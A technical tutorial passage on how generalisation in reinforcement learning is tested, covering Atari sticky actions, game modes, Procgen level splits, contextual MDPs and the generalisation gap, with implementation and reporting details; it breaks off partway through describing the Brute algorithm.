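# How generalisation in reinforcement learning is tested with sticky actions, game modes and procedurally generated levels

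## Why a high training score does not show that an agent generalises

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a program learns by trial and error which actions bring reward. Video games have been a popular testing ground since the early 2010s because they come with a score and a computer can play them millions of times. A program that has trained well on a game gets a high score in that game, but it generalises only if it can also cope with unreliable controls, slightly different rules or new levels. For years, the usual experiments could not show whether a program could do this.

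Breakout, an Atari game of the 1970s, illustrates the basic terms. The player slides a bat along the bottom of the screen to bounce a ball into a wall of bricks, scoring points for each brick broken and losing a life for each missed ball. The agent is the program that learns to play. At each step it receives an observation (the picture on the screen) and chooses an action (left, right, fire or nothing), then receives a new picture and a reward, which is the change in score. The agent's policy is its rule for choosing an action from what it observes. In most current work the policy is a neural network. An episode is one play of the game, until the last life is lost, and the return is the total reward from that episode. Training adjusts the policy to increase the return.

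### How a program plays Atari

Most Atari research runs on the Arcade Learning Environment (ALE). Bellemare, Naddaf and colleagues introduced it in *The Arcade Learning Environment* (2013) as a platform for testing general-purpose learning programs. The ALE connects an agent to Stella, an emulator of the Atari 2600 console. The console drew 60 frames a second, and its joystick and button allowed 18 actions.

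Agents rarely choose an action on every frame. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), which introduced the deep Q-network (DQN), describes the usual shortcut, frame skip, in which the agent chooses an action on every kth frame and the emulator repeats it on the frames between. Choosing an action takes far more computation than running the emulator, so the agent can play roughly k times as many games in the same time. With k = 4, the agent chooses an action every fifteenth of a second, according to *Learning from the memory of Atari 2600* (2016).

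Skipping frames can hide objects from the agent, because Atari games often draw an object only on some frames. Enemy shots in Space Invaders appear on every second frame, and an agent that received only the wrong frames would never see them. The software therefore usually merges the last two frames of each skip into one picture. It then gives the policy the four most recent pictures together, a step known as frame stacking, because a single picture from Breakout doesn't show which way the ball is moving. Castro (2025), in *The Formalism-Implementation Gap in Reinforcement Learning Research*, gives four skipped and four stacked frames as today's defaults, and shows that changing either can change DQN's scores a great deal. Anyone comparing two published scores needs to check these settings first, and also whether training length is counted in frames or decisions. The usual 200 million frames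 are 50 million decisions, or about 38 days of continuous play.

### Why a memorised sequence can score well

Almost all the games in the ALE are deterministic. An episode always begins in the same state, and the same sequence of actions always leads to the same outcome, as Machado, Bellemare and colleagues (2017), in *Revisiting the Arcade Learning Environment*, point out. (The ALE's current documentation, Farama Foundation's *Environments*, drops the "almost".)

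Atari 2600 games are deterministic, but people who owned the console would not have noticed. Hausknecht and Stone (2015) explain why in *The Impact of Determinism on Learning Atari 2600 Games*. Many games used pseudo-random numbers, for instance to make enemies in River Raid harder to predict, but the programmers had to fix the generator's starting value in the cartridge. They therefore advanced the generator once per frame, including on the title screen, so that the numbers depended on the unpredictable moment when a person started playing. A program that starts on the same frame every time gets the same numbers every time.

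In a deterministic game, each state follows from the previous state and action by $s_{t+1} = f(s_t, a_t)$, where $f$ is the emulator's rule. Every state therefore depends only on the starting state $s_0$ and the actions so far. If a policy makes no random choices and picks the actions $a_0, a_1, \dots, a_{T-1}$ during an episode, replaying that list from $s_0$ with the screen switched off produces the same states and the same return. So for every such closed-loop policy, which chooses each action from what it observes, there is an open-loop policy, a fixed list of actions, with exactly the same score. Even a high return in a deterministic game therefore does not show whether the agent is responding to what it observes.

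Machado and colleagues showed that an agent can score well without generalising, using an algorithm called the Brute. It stores a tree of all its past actions and observations, follows the best path found so far, and occasionally tries a random action to look for a better one. Nothing it learns about one screen carries over to a similar screen. After 50 million frames it averaged 6,909 points in Asterix, where DQN averaged 3,501, and 1,432 in Space Invaders, where DQN averaged 673. It did much worse than DQN in the other three games of that comparison, scoring 1.1 in Freeway against DQN's 32.2. But in an earlier study that used a different way of scoring, it beat the best learning method of the time on 45 of 55 games.

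None of this proves that DQN and its relatives memorise in the same way. A network that receives four recent frames has no stored list of moves to follow, but it can fit the narrow range of screens that its own play produces in a perfectly repeatable game. *Emergent Sparsity in Frozen Random CNN Feature Extractors for Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) gives a recent example, using agents whose image-processing layers keep their random starting weights. Two of these agents learned Breakout without any noise and scored about 351 and 303. When the environment began to repeat their previous action a quarter of the time, both fell to about 26. These agents did respond to the screen, but their timing suited a game that always carries out the chosen action. Part of the drop is probably because the noise makes the game harder, since three agents in the same study that had trained with it scored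 only 49 to 63 under it.

### Training and testing on the same game

Determinism mattered more because researchers mostly tested their agents on the same game they had trained them on. In *A Survey of Zero-shot Generalisation in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Kirk, Zhang and colleagues (2021) contrast Atari work, which evaluates a policy on exactly the environment it trained on, with supervised learning (learning from labelled examples), where the standard assumption is that test data are kept separate from training data.

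Bellemare and colleagues divided the games into a training set and a test set, but carried over only the learning algorithm's settings, such as how large a step it takes at each update. They then trained a new agent on each test game. This checks whether a learning method works on many games, but not whether any trained policy works outside its own game. The textbook *Learning to Play* (2026) states that DQN used the same network design and training procedure for every game, but a network that had learned one game could not play another well. Dividing the games this way has since become less common. According to Castro, researchers now tend to report results on the same games they used for tuning.

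Researchers still score Atari agents on their performance during training. *Mastering Atari 2600 Games with Discovered Options* (Lintunen and Machado, 2026) presents Wayfarer, an agent that discovers reusable skills and applies them in ten difficult games. Lintunen and Machado add noise to the controls, train for 200 million frames, and use the mean return over the last tenth of training as the score, with no separate evaluation. Machado and colleagues had a decent reason for proposing this method in 2017, since it rewards an agent that improves steadily over one whose performance spikes and then collapses. Lintunen and Machado also show two skills from the first room of Montezuma's Revenge working in rooms the agent had not yet entered. This is evidence of generalisation, but it covers only selected skills and does not count towards the score.

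Testing an agent on different levels shows most clearly how misleading its training score can be. *Illuminating Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning through Procedural Level Generation* (2018) reports that policies trained on a single level of a game called Zelda came close to the highest achievable score on that level. On other levels of the game, they often scored below a policy that picks actions at random.

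### Contexts and the generalisation gap

Researchers use the term "context" to specify what differs between training and test. *Contextual Markov Decision Processes* (Hallak, Di Castro and Mannor, 2015) introduced it as a hidden, static parameter that affects an environment's behaviour and rewards. Its example is a website visitor whose age, location and device affect what the visitor does. The meaning has hardly changed since, and *Before We Adapt* (2026) describes contexts as long-term properties of the environment that stay fixed during an episode. In a video game, the context might be the number from which the software generates a level, or the game variant the player has selected.

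The formal version builds on the Markov decision process, the standard mathematical model of reinforcement learning. That model consists of a set of states, a set of actions $A$, a reward function $R$, a transition function $T$ that gives the probability of each next state, and a distribution over starting states. A contextual Markov decision process, in the form that Kirk and colleagues use, adds a set of contexts $C$ and a distribution $p(c)$ over them:

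$$\mathcal{M} = (S', A, O, R, T, C, \phi, p(s' \mid c), p(c))$$

Here $S'$ is the set of underlying game states (in Breakout, the positions of bat, ball and bricks), $O$ is the set of possible observations, and $\phi$ turns a state and a context into an observation. An episode then runs as follows. The environment draws a context $c$ from $p(c)$, draws a starting state from $p(s' \mid c)$, and lets the agent play, with rewards and transitions that may both depend on $c$. What makes $c$ a context, and not just one more part of the state, is that it cannot change until the next episode:

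$$T\big((s_2, c_2) \mid (s_1, c_1), a\big) = 0 \quad \text{whenever } c_2 \neq c_1$$

The definition does not specify whether the agent observes the context. For example, an agent may receive a picture of a level without receiving the number used to generate it.

Kirk and colleagues do not count the random seed behind chance events within an episode as a context, because nobody can choose it outside a simulator. On that reading, a game with noisy controls is a single context as long as the level of noise stays the same. An agent that trains without noise and is then tested with it has moved from one context to another.

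A test of generalisation starts with a choice of training contexts $C_{train}$ and test contexts $C_{test}$. The agent learns on the training contexts only. In a zero-shot test it then plays in the test contexts with no further training there, and the learning algorithm gets no data from them beforehand. Write $J_{train}(\pi)$ for the expected return of a policy $\pi$ when the environment draws its contexts from $C_{train}$, and $J_{test}(\pi)$ for its expected return when they come from $C_{test}$. The generalisation gap, as Kirk and colleagues define it, is the difference:

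$$\text{gap}(\pi) = J_{train}(\pi) - J_{test}(\pi)$$

Suppose that, after training, an agent averages 10 points on the levels it trained on and 5 on new ones. Its generalisation gap is 10 − 5 = 5 points. A second agent averages 7 on the training levels and 6 on the new ones, a gap of 1. Someone who saw only the training scores would pick the first agent, even though the second does better on average on the new levels. Both averages should be reported with the gap, because an agent that has learned nothing can also have a gap near zero. *What Does a ProcGen Generalization Gap Measure?* (2026) argues for reporting the score of random play as well.

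The traditional Atari experiment uses the same single context for training and test, so the two terms in this formula are equal and the gap is zero for every policy, including the Brute's.

### Three questions inside "does it generalise?"

"Does the agent generalise?" can mean at least three things, and each has its own kind of test.

A high training score does not show whether the agent reacts to what it observes or would play the same moves with the screen switched off. Adding randomness to the same game can test this. With sticky actions, at each frame there is a fixed probability that the environment repeats the previously executed action instead of taking the agent's new choice, so a memorised list of moves soon stops matching the state of the game. The ALE has offered this setting, on by default, since version 0.5.0. Farama Foundation's *Environment Specifications* describes its purpose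 as separating research on finding a good trajectory from research on robust control.

A high training score also does not show whether the agent copes when the game itself changes. Many Atari cartridges contain variants that the designers built in, and a researcher can train an agent on one game mode and test it on another. Breakout has 12 modes and two difficulty settings in the ALE, which makes 24 versions, while Montezuma's Revenge has only one.

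An agent that does not rely on a fixed list of moves can still do badly when the game changes. *Deep Reinforcement Learning Agents are not even close to Human Intelligence* (Blüml, Tatai and colleagues, 2025) evaluated agents trained with sticky actions, which could not have relied on such a list. Every type of agent performed significantly worse across a set of altered Atari games, although most of the changes made the games easier. The paper's leading example is Pong, where the opponent's paddle follows the ball so closely that agents learn to watch the paddle.

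Procedural generation can test whether an agent copes with new levels of a game whose rules stay the same. An algorithm builds each level from a number, called the seed, and the agent trains on levels from some seeds and is tested on levels from others. *Quantifying Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2018) did this with a platform game called CoinRun, drawing training and test levels from the same distribution so that the gap between the two scores would measure overfitting. The design is still used, for example in *Understanding and Improving Hyperbolic Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2025), where agents train on 200 levels of each game in the Procgen suite and are tested on levels drawn from all those the generator can make at the same difficulty. That paper's Atari experiments still use deterministic games, with a random number of idle steps at the start of each episode.

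## Choosing what to change between training and test

An evaluator has to decide how the test games will differ from the training games. An agent that fails when enemies move faster has a different problem from one that fails when the background turns blue. If both change at once, the evaluator cannot tell from the score alone which change caused the failure.

### Four things that can change

Kirk and colleagues sort the possibilities by the part of the contextual Markov decision process that depends on the context:

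- the starting state, $p(s' \mid c)$, which in a game mostly means the layout of the level, such as where the walls of a maze stand
- the dynamics, $T$, meaning what follows from each action, such as how fast the cars on a road move
- the appearance, $\phi$, meaning how a given state looks on the screen
- the reward, $R$, meaning what earns points

Most benchmarks change several of these together. Of the 55 environments in the survey, 42 vary the starting state, 29 the appearance, 20 the reward and 19 the dynamics. Only one varies just the dynamics, and none varies just the reward. This is largely because rearranging or repainting objects is easier than building a simulator with adjustable physics.

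Several benchmarks from 2026 isolate a single kind of change. Cherepanov, Zelezetsky and colleagues (2026), in *KAGE-Bench*, use a simple platform game with 34 pairs of training and test settings. Each pair differs in one aspect of the picture, such as the background or the lighting, while the physics and rewards stay the same. Write $O_\xi(o \mid s)$ for the probability that state $s$ produces picture $o$ under visual setting $\xi$. A policy that reacts only to the current picture then chooses action $a$ in state $s$ with probability

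$$\pi_\xi(a \mid s) = \sum_o \pi(a \mid o)\, O_\xi(o \mid s)$$

Changing $\xi$ changes only these probabilities. The game itself is no harder, so any difference in expected return must come from the agent acting differently.

*TAPE* (Pan, 2026) changes only the dynamics between training and test. The agent sees a row of 32 cells, each 0 or 1, and tries to turn them all to 0. At each step it flips one cell, and then a hidden rule updates every cell based on its own value and its neighbours' values. The agent trains on some rules and is tested on others. Pan chose the held-out rules to be as varied as possible, and 22 of the 30 turned out to be chaotic. This test set may be harder than the training set, which would widen the generalisation gap regardless of what the agent has learned.

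When the reward changes, the agent also needs some sign of what now earns points. In *Building2Building* (Taboga, Veilleux and colleagues, 2026), agents control heating and ventilation in simulated buildings. One test keeps the building the same but changes the target temperatures and the penalty for using energy. Where the targets vary over time, the agent's observations include them. Another test changes which equipment the agent controls, which falls outside the survey's four categories because they assume a fixed set of actions.

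### Where the three designs fall

Sticky actions change a game's dynamics, but Machado and colleagues propose them as a standard for both training and evaluation. The stickiness $\varsigma$, the probability that the environment repeats the previous action, is the same in both, usually 0.25. Training and test therefore share a single context, as in the traditional Atari experiment. The generalisation gap is zero for every policy, so evidence of generalisation has to come from the return itself.

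A researcher can create a gap by training with $\varsigma = 0$ and testing with $\varsigma = 0.25$. Researchers disagree about whether agents should be allowed to train without noise. Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues (2019) argue in *Go-Explore* that it depends on the problem. A robot can often train in a simulator that its designers have made deterministic, and only the finished policy has to cope with unpredictable events. Their own method searches a deterministic game for high-scoring sequences of moves, then trains a neural network to do as well under noise, so even their final scores come from dynamics that the network had already met in training.

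Game modes provide new contexts. In *Generalization and Regularization in DQN*, Farebrother, Machado and Bowling (2018) proposed training an agent on a game's default flavour (one mode combined with one difficulty setting) and testing it on the others. Flavours differ in how much they change. In Freeway, where a chicken crosses a busy road, mode 1 introduces buses, puts more vehicles in some lanes and speeds up all the traffic, so appearance, layout and dynamics change together. Difficulty 1 changes only what happens in a collision, sending the chicken back to the start instead of down one lane. Breakout's mode 12 hides the bricks until the ball hits them. An evaluator can therefore often find a flavour that isolates one kind of change by reading the descriptions.

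In Procgen, the seed determines the layout, the artwork, and where and when enemies and objects appear, but the rules of each game stay the same (Cobbe, Hesse and colleagues, 2020, *Leveraging Procedural Generation to Benchmark Reinforcement Learning*). Everything within a level is deterministic, so Procgen tests an agent on new levels but not on unreliable controls. Cherepanov and colleagues point out that the gap between training and test scores also mixes the effects of appearance and layout.

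| Design | Layout | Dynamics | Appearance | Reward | Noise during play | Contexts available |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sticky actions in training and test | same | same | same | same | yes | one |
| Sticky actions in the test only | same | changes | same | same | in the test only | one for each level of stickiness |
| Atari game modes | can change | can change | can change | same | only with sticky actions on | 414 flavours across 48 games |
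| Procgen levels | changes | same | changes | same | none | practically unlimited seeds |

### One training level, a small set or nearly all of them

You can't predict what a level will be like from its seed, so level 8 need not resemble level 7 any more than level 70,000 does. An evaluator who controls only the seeds can therefore choose how many levels the agent trains on, but not what kind. Kirk and colleagues distinguish three protocols.

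The most demanding protocol is to train on one level and test on the full range. The agent would have to work out from a single example which features belong to the game and which belong only to that level. The survey found no purely seed-based benchmark that used this protocol, probably because it is so difficult. The single-level Zelda experiment described earlier came close.

The second protocol is to train on a small set of levels and test on the full range. It measures how much of what an agent learns on the training levels carries over to the rest. The training set has to be small enough for the agent to overfit to it, or there will be little gap between training and test performance to measure. Cobbe and colleagues recommend 200 training levels at Procgen's easy setting and 500 at the hard one. The full range includes the training levels, but with so many seeds the overlap hardly matters.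 *Understanding and Stabilizing Deep Q-Learning via Controlled Bootstrapping and Regulated Value Dynamics* (2026) avoids the overlap by training on levels 0 to 199 and testing on levels from 200 upwards.

In the third protocol, the agent trains on the full range of levels except for a few seeds held out for testing. It rarely sees the same level twice, so memorising individual levels helps little. A good score shows that the agent can play the generator's levels, but not that it could have learned to do so from a few hundred of them. Kirk and colleagues consider this a weak test of generalisation, but argue that it should replace evaluation on the training environment as the default throughout reinforcement learning.

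Because one benchmark can support all three protocols, a statement that an agent "generalises on Procgen" means little without the number of training levels.

Procgen's only other control over the levels is a crude choice between easy and hard. *C-Procgen* (Tan, Wang and Wang, 2023) shows that some levels from the easy setting are harder than some from the hard setting. The paper's modified version of the suite lets researchers set more than 200 parameters, including the agent's speed and the size of the map. It has no standard test protocol, so researchers have to choose the training and test ranges themselves.

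### Interpolation, unseen combinations and extrapolation

When researchers can set a factor directly, they can test the agent on values inside the range it trained on (interpolation) or outside it (extrapolation). With two or more factors, they can also test it on new combinations of values it saw in training.

Kirk and colleagues illustrate this with a simulated world that has adjustable friction $f$ and gravity $g$. In some training episodes friction varies between 0.5 and 1 while gravity stays at 1. In the others gravity varies between 0.5 and 1 while friction stays at 1:

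$$C_{train} = \{(f, 1) : 0.5 \le f \le 1\} \cup \{(1, g) : 0.5 \le g \le 1\}$$

On a graph, these settings form two lines that meet at (1, 1). A test at $f = 0.5$, $g = 1$ lies on one of the lines, so it is interpolation. Tests at (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) are unseen combinations because they use values the agent has seen separately but never together. A test at (0.2, 0.5) is extrapolation because the friction is lower than any in training, and so is a test at (1.1, 1.5), where both factors are out of range.

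The survey's formal definition of an unseen combination does not quite fit this example. It requires the test point to lie within the convex hull of the training set, the smallest shape without dents that contains every training point. Here the hull is the triangle in which $f$ and $g$ are at most 1 and $f + g$ is at least 1.5. The coordinates of (0.5, 0.5) and (0.5, 0.9) add up to 1.0 and 1.4, so both points fall outside. Checking each factor against its own training range is simpler and gives the classification in the example.

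An agent trained on those two lines never sees friction and gravity change together, so it gets no data on how they interact. Varying both at once in training, even over a narrow range, makes all of these tests easier.

In an early study, *Assessing Generalization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Packer, Gao and colleagues (2018) tested interpolation and extrapolation separately. They made three versions of each of six simulated control tasks, such as balancing a pole on a cart. The first version kept every physical parameter at its default value. The second drew each parameter from a range around its default, and the third drew each from the intervals on either side of that range. An agent trained on the second version and tested on the third has to extrapolate on every parameter at once. As expected, the agents did worse at this than at interpolation.

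Some factors, unlike the number of enemies, have no natural order. Whether the bricks in Breakout are visible or hidden is one example. No value of such a factor lies between others, so any value that did not occur in training counts as extrapolation. Most tests on a new game mode are of this type, but Hero's modes are ordered because they start the player at progressively later levels. The choice of level generator can also be an unordered factor. *Beyond Specialization* (2026) trains navigation policies on maps from one generator and tests them on 1,000 maps from each of four, so most of the test maps differ in kind from the training maps.

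### Which tests are reasonable

Kirk and colleagues rank the kinds of test from easiest to hardest, partly following earlier work:

1. interpolation on an ordered factor
2. familiar values of an unordered factor in new combinations
3. extrapolation on an ordered factor
4. extrapolation on an unordered factor

A test also becomes harder as more factors take new values or combinations, and as the training range gets narrower. More training contexts make the test easier. More practice in the same contexts helps only up to a point, because it adds little variety. This ranking is based mainly on reasoning and is only partial. For example, it doesn't determine whether a slight extrapolation on three factors is harder than a large one on a single factor. Game modes are also difficult to rank. They belong at the hard end of the list, but Farebrother and colleagues note that the console's tiny memory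 prevented the flavours of a game from differing very much.

When the change between training and test is very hard, an agent's failure may not be informative. The survey's example is NetHack, a dungeon game with many kinds of monsters and objects. An agent trained from scratch on one level may meet monsters on another that it has never seen, and nothing in its experience indicates whether they are dangerous. A person might guess from a monster's name, but that uses knowledge from outside the game.

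Close similarity between training and test does not guarantee success. Malik, Li and Ravikumar (2021) prove in *When Is Generalizable Reinforcement Learning Tractable?* that learning to generalise across a set of environments can take an impractical amount of experience in the worst case, even when the environments have very similar dynamics and rewards, one policy is optimal for all of them, and each is easy to solve separately. Ordinary video games may not be this difficult, but an evaluator needs a more specific reason to expect generalisation than a general resemblance between the games.

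Additional assumptions can supply that reason. *Zero-Shot Context Generalization in Reinforcement Learning from Few Training Contexts* (2025) trains an agent in a single context, approximates how dynamics and rewards change close to it, and uses the approximation to generate experience for nearby contexts. In Pan's row of cells, DQN reached the goal in about 5% of episodes under held-out rules, which is unsurprising because the current row does not show which rule applies. A controller that started with a list of candidate rules and updated its beliefs after every move succeeded in about 20%. A planner that knew the true rule but had limited time to search succeeded in about 19%. Without the planner's score for comparison, DQN's score would look like a much larger failure to generalise than it was.

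### Matching the design to the question

- To find out whether an agent responds to the screen or depends on a memorised sequence, use sticky actions in both training and test, and look at the return.
- To find out whether a policy trained with perfect controls can cope with unreliable ones, turn sticky actions on only for the test. Train a second agent with them on for comparison, because the noise may make the game harder for any agent.
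- To find out whether an agent can handle a variant of a game it knows, train on the default Atari flavour and test on others, choosing flavours that change as little as possible at once.
- To find out whether an agent can play new levels under the same rules, train on 200 or 500 Procgen levels and test on the rest.
- To find out whether an agent can handle a particular change, such as larger maps or a faster character, use an environment with adjustable parameters, and decide beforehand which test values are interpolation, new combinations or extrapolation.

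## Setting up sticky actions

Sticky actions have one parameter, the stickiness $\varsigma$, but the same value can produce very different amounts of noise depending on how the software applies it.

### The rule

If the agent chooses action $a$ on frame $t$, the action $A_t$ that the environment executes is

$$A_t = \begin{cases} a & \text{with probability } 1-\varsigma \\ A_{t-1} & \text{with probability } \varsigma \end{cases}$$

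Here $A_{t-1}$ is the action the environment executed on the previous frame, which may have been a repeat. Suppose an agent playing Breakout has been moving the bat left and now chooses right. With the usual $\varsigma = 0.25$, the bat goes right on the next frame three times out of four. Otherwise it goes left for one more frame, and the same odds apply on the following frame if the agent still chooses right. Once the bat is moving right, the noise has no effect until the agent chooses a different action, because repeating the previous action changes nothing.

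The Farama Foundation, which maintains the ALE, says 0.25 was the highest repeat probability at which people testing the games noticed no lag in the controls.

### How late a new action arrives

Suppose the agent changes its action and keeps asking for the new one. For the new action to start after exactly $k$ repeats of the old one, the first $k$ draws must all be repeats, each with probability $\varsigma$, and the next draw must not be. The draws are independent, so the number of repeats $K$ follows a geometric distribution:

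$$P(K = k) = \varsigma^k(1-\varsigma), \qquad E[K] = \frac{\varsigma}{1-\varsigma}$$

At $\varsigma = 0.25$ the average delay is a third of a frame, or about 6 milliseconds. The new action starts immediately 75% of the time, one frame late 19% of the time and two frames late 5% of the time.

Machado and colleagues print this probability as $(1-\varsigma)^k\varsigma$, which swaps $\varsigma$ and $1-\varsigma$ and contradicts their own rule. Under the printed formula, the new action would start immediately ($k = 0$) only 25% of the time, instead of the 75% their rule implies, and the average delay would be three frames.

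The environment decides at random on every frame whether to repeat the previous action, including the frames the agent skips, so the rule is the same with or without frame skip. With a frame skip of 4, the agent's chosen action is never executed only if the environment repeats the previous action on all four frames, which has a probability of $0.25^4$, or about 0.4%.

The same noise disrupts a memorised sequence much more. Each change of action starts on time with probability 0.75, so all the changes in a sequence with 20 of them start on time with probability $0.75^{20}$, or about 0.3%. An agent that makes 15 decisions a second can get through 20 changes in under two seconds. After a late action, an agent that watches the screen can adjust its next decision, but an agent that follows a fixed list continues with the same actions. This is why the Brute loses most of its score when sticky actions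 are on.

### Noise per frame or per decision

Some software draws once per decision instead of once per frame. If the draw is a repeat, the old action then lasts for all four frames. The two versions have the same stickiness on paper but differ a great deal in practice:

| With stickiness 0.25 and frame skip 4 | One draw per frame | One draw per decision |
|---|---|---|
| Chance of losing a whole decision after a change of action | 0.4% | 25% |
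| Average delay if the agent keeps asking | 1/3 of a frame | 4/3 frames |
| Chance that a list with 20 changes runs exactly on time | 0.3% | 0.3% |

Choosing at random once per decision whether to repeat the previous action makes the game harder for an agent that responds to the screen, but a memorised list of actions is no less likely to run on time. When the list runs late, it is late by at least four frames.

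The ALE applies its own setting, `repeat_action_probability`, at every frame. Gymnasium, a widely used library of reinforcement learning environments, also has a wrapper called StickyAction, which is code that sits between the agent and the game. Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.stateful_action* shows that this wrapper makes one random draw, to determine whether to repeat the previous action, each time it receives an action. The noise is therefore per decision if the environment inside the wrapper skips four frames, and per frame if the frame skipping happens outside the wrapper.

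For Atari games it is simpler to use the ALE setting without the wrapper, since using both would add the noise twice. Frame skip can also be applied twice, because both the ALE and Gymnasium's standard Atari preprocessing support it. The example in Farama Foundation's *Source code for gymnasium.wrappers.atari_preprocessing* avoids this by setting the ALE's frame skip to 1 and letting the preprocessing skip four frames. The ALE still makes a random draw on every frame to determine whether the previous action repeats.

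If a game has its own random events, the sticky-action wrapper also needs a separate stream of random numbers. Otherwise the wrapper and the game may draw the same numbers from the same seed, which would make the repeated actions correlated with the game's random events. Farama Foundation's *Source code for pettingzoo.utils.wrappers.sticky_action*, from a library for multiplayer games, describes this problem and avoids it by deriving a second stream from the seed.

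### What the software does by default

Whether an agent trains with sticky actions can depend on the environment's name. Since version 0.11, the ALE has registered two environments for each game. `ALE/Pong-v5` has a stickiness of 0.25 and a frame skip of 4, while `PongNoFrameskip-v4` has a stickiness of 0 and a frame skip of 1. The Farama Foundation describes the NoFrameskip version as the most popular. Researchers who use it get a deterministic game unless they change the stickiness setting.

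Several tools for running games faster or remotely also leave sticky actions off by default. Farama Foundation's *ALE Vector Environment Guide* gives 0 as the default stickiness of `AtariVectorEnv`, which runs many copies of a game in parallel. EnvPool, which also runs games in parallel, has the same default, as does the Atari environment in Hugging Face's *OpenEnv documentation*.

According to the Farama Foundation's *ALE Release Notes*, the v5 defaults changed in February 2022. Version 0.7.4 reduced the frame skip from 5 to 4 and replaced the full set of 18 actions with a smaller set for each game. Agents in two papers that both report using v5 may therefore have been trained on different tasks. It is safest to set every value explicitly and publish the values with the ALE version number.

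Sticky actions can also interfere with starting a game. In Breakout, nothing moves until the player presses fire, at the beginning and after each lost life. If the software presses fire for a single frame after some other action, a quarter of those presses will fail, and the game will stay frozen until a later press succeeds.

### Why the environment repeats the previous action

Machado and colleagues wanted noise that depends on as little of the past as possible, does not make the games harder for agents that never relied on determinism, and can be added in the ALE without changes to the Stella emulator.

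The first aim is to keep the game close to a Markov decision process, where the probability of each next state depends only on the current state and action. Let $f$ be the emulator's transition rule and $b$ the last executed action. When the agent chooses action $a$ in state $s$, the next state is $f(s, a)$ with probability $1-\varsigma$ and $f(s, b)$ with probability $\varsigma$. Besides $s$ and $a$, these probabilities depend only on $b$. The agent doesn't observe $b$ directly, but can often infer it from movement on the screen.

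The second aim is only approximately met. The Farama Foundation warns that a stickiness of 0.25 can lower agents' scores and advises researchers to check the setting before comparing training curves.

Machado and colleagues use the game Q\*bert to show how sticky actions differ from a random delay. The player hops around a pyramid of cubes and loses a life by hopping off the edge. Suppose the agent is in mid-hop towards a cube at the edge and switches to doing nothing before it lands. With sticky actions, the environment randomly determines on every frame whether to repeat the previous action, so the old command has only a 0.4% chance of lasting four more frames. With a random delay, the old command continues until the delay runs out. If the delay is longer than the rest of the hop, the character hops again and falls.

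The `repeat_action_duration` setting in Gymnasium's StickyAction wrapper can bring this problem back. It makes each repeat last for a chosen number of steps, during which the wrapper ignores the agent's chosen actions. The default value of 1 gives ordinary sticky actions.

### Other ways to add randomness

The least intrusive methods randomise only the start of an episode. With initial no-ops, the software does nothing for a random number of steps before the agent takes over. Castro lists 30 as the default maximum in three popular libraries, Gymnasium, Dopamine and Stable-Baselines3. That allows at most 31 different starts. The game is deterministic after each one, so an algorithm like the Brute can still do well by learning a good sequence of actions for each start. In Freeway, the idle steps have no effect.

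Human starts draw the first state from a recording of a person playing. This puts the agent in more varied situations, but the rest of the episode is still deterministic, and the researcher's choice of recording affects the result. Scores from different starts also aren't comparable. For example, an agent can score 21 points in a full game of Pong, but not if it joins late.

Some researchers combine random starts with sticky actions. *VS-Bench* (2025), which tests models that take both images and text as input, uses a stickiness of 0.25 in Pong together with 1 to 30 idle steps at the start of each episode.

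Another option is to add noise throughout the episode by occasionally replacing the agent's action with a random one. Many agents already explore this way during training. However, the environment may then execute an action the agent never chose. An agent standing still at the edge of Q\*bert's pyramid is safe under sticky actions, because repeating "do nothing" keeps it in place, but a random action could make it jump off.

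Random frame skips are closer to sticky actions. The environment executes every action the agent chooses, but for a random number of frames (two, three or four in the older v0 and v4 Atari environments). Each new action starts immediately, so the agent reacts without delay, but it can't respond to anything that happens before the action ends. The varying length also complicates discounting, which gives later rewards less weight, because the same number of decisions can cover different amounts of game time.

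In asynchronous play, the game does not wait for the agent. This happens naturally with robots and in some versions of Minecraft and StarCraft. It discourages memorisation, but results depend on the speed of the computer and its connections. A fast enough setup becomes deterministic again.

In *Handling Delay in Real-Time Reinforcement Learning*, Anokin, Rishav and colleagues (2025) make this kind of delay easier to reproduce by measuring it in game steps. Each layer of the agent's neural network takes $\delta$ steps to compute, so an ordinary network with $N$ layers acts on an observation that is $N\delta$ steps old. If a layer takes more than one step, the environment repeats the last action in the meantime, as it does under sticky actions. However, a fixed delay adds no randomness, so in a deterministic game an agent could still memorise a sequence of actions that allows for it.

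### Settings to use and report

The original recommendations of Machado and colleagues differ in several ways from what a researcher gets from the ALE's v5 environments today:

| Setting | Machado and colleagues | ALE v5 default |
|---|---|---|
| Stickiness | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| Frame skip | 5 | 4 |
| Actions available | all 18 | only those that have an effect in the game |
| Longest episode | 18,000 frames (5 minutes) | 108,000 frames (30 minutes) |
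| End of episode | game over | game over |
| Score | mean of the last 100 training episodes | the researcher decides |

Some researchers end each training episode when the agent loses a life, hoping that it will learn to avoid losing lives. Machado and colleagues advise against this because it uses information specific to each game and can lower performance. Castro shows that the choice can change DQN's scores considerably. The option is off by default in Gymnasium and Dopamine but on in Stable-Baselines3 and CleanRL, so researchers who keep the defaults may be training on different tasks.

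The set of actions matters too. In Phoenix, for example, the smaller set has 8 actions instead of 18, so the agent has fewer useless actions to rule out. According to *Deep Double Q-learning* (2025), most research with sticky actions still uses the smaller set. That paper uses all 18 actions and ends episodes only at game over. *Accelerating Q-learning through Efficient Value-Sharing across Actions* (2026) does the same on 57 games.

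Machado and colleagues average the agent's scores over the last 100 training episodes before it reaches 10, 50, 100 and 200 million frames. Reporting all four averages lets researchers with less computing power compare their results with those from the earlier points. Reporting the best score from any point in training would be more flattering, but when scores are noisy, the highest is partly luck. Anyone who picks the best policy should therefore test it again on new episodes.

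A report should also give the number of separate training runs, the number of idle steps at the start, and how often the agent takes random actions during evaluation. In the experiments of Machado and colleagues, DQN's final rate of random actions was 1%. The score should use the game's original points. Many libraries, including the ALE's vector environment, limit each reward to between −1 and 1 by default to make learning more stable. The sum of those limited rewards is not the game score.

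## What sticky actions detect and what they miss

Sticky actions detect an agent that replays a fixed list of moves. They are much less useful for detecting an agent that responds to the screen but has memorised the particular levels it trained on.

### How the Brute memorises a game

The tree in which the Brute stores its past play consists of histories. A history is the complete list of actions and observations since the episode began. The start of the game is the root, and each action the Brute has tried adds a branch. The Brute learns as follows:

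1. Each episode starts at the root.
2. At each history, the Brute usually takes the action with the highest stored value. Occasionally it takes a random action instead. At a history it has never visited, all actions tie, so it picks one at random.
3. When the episode ends, the Brute adds the new histories to the tree. It then works backwards from the last step and updates the value of every action it took.
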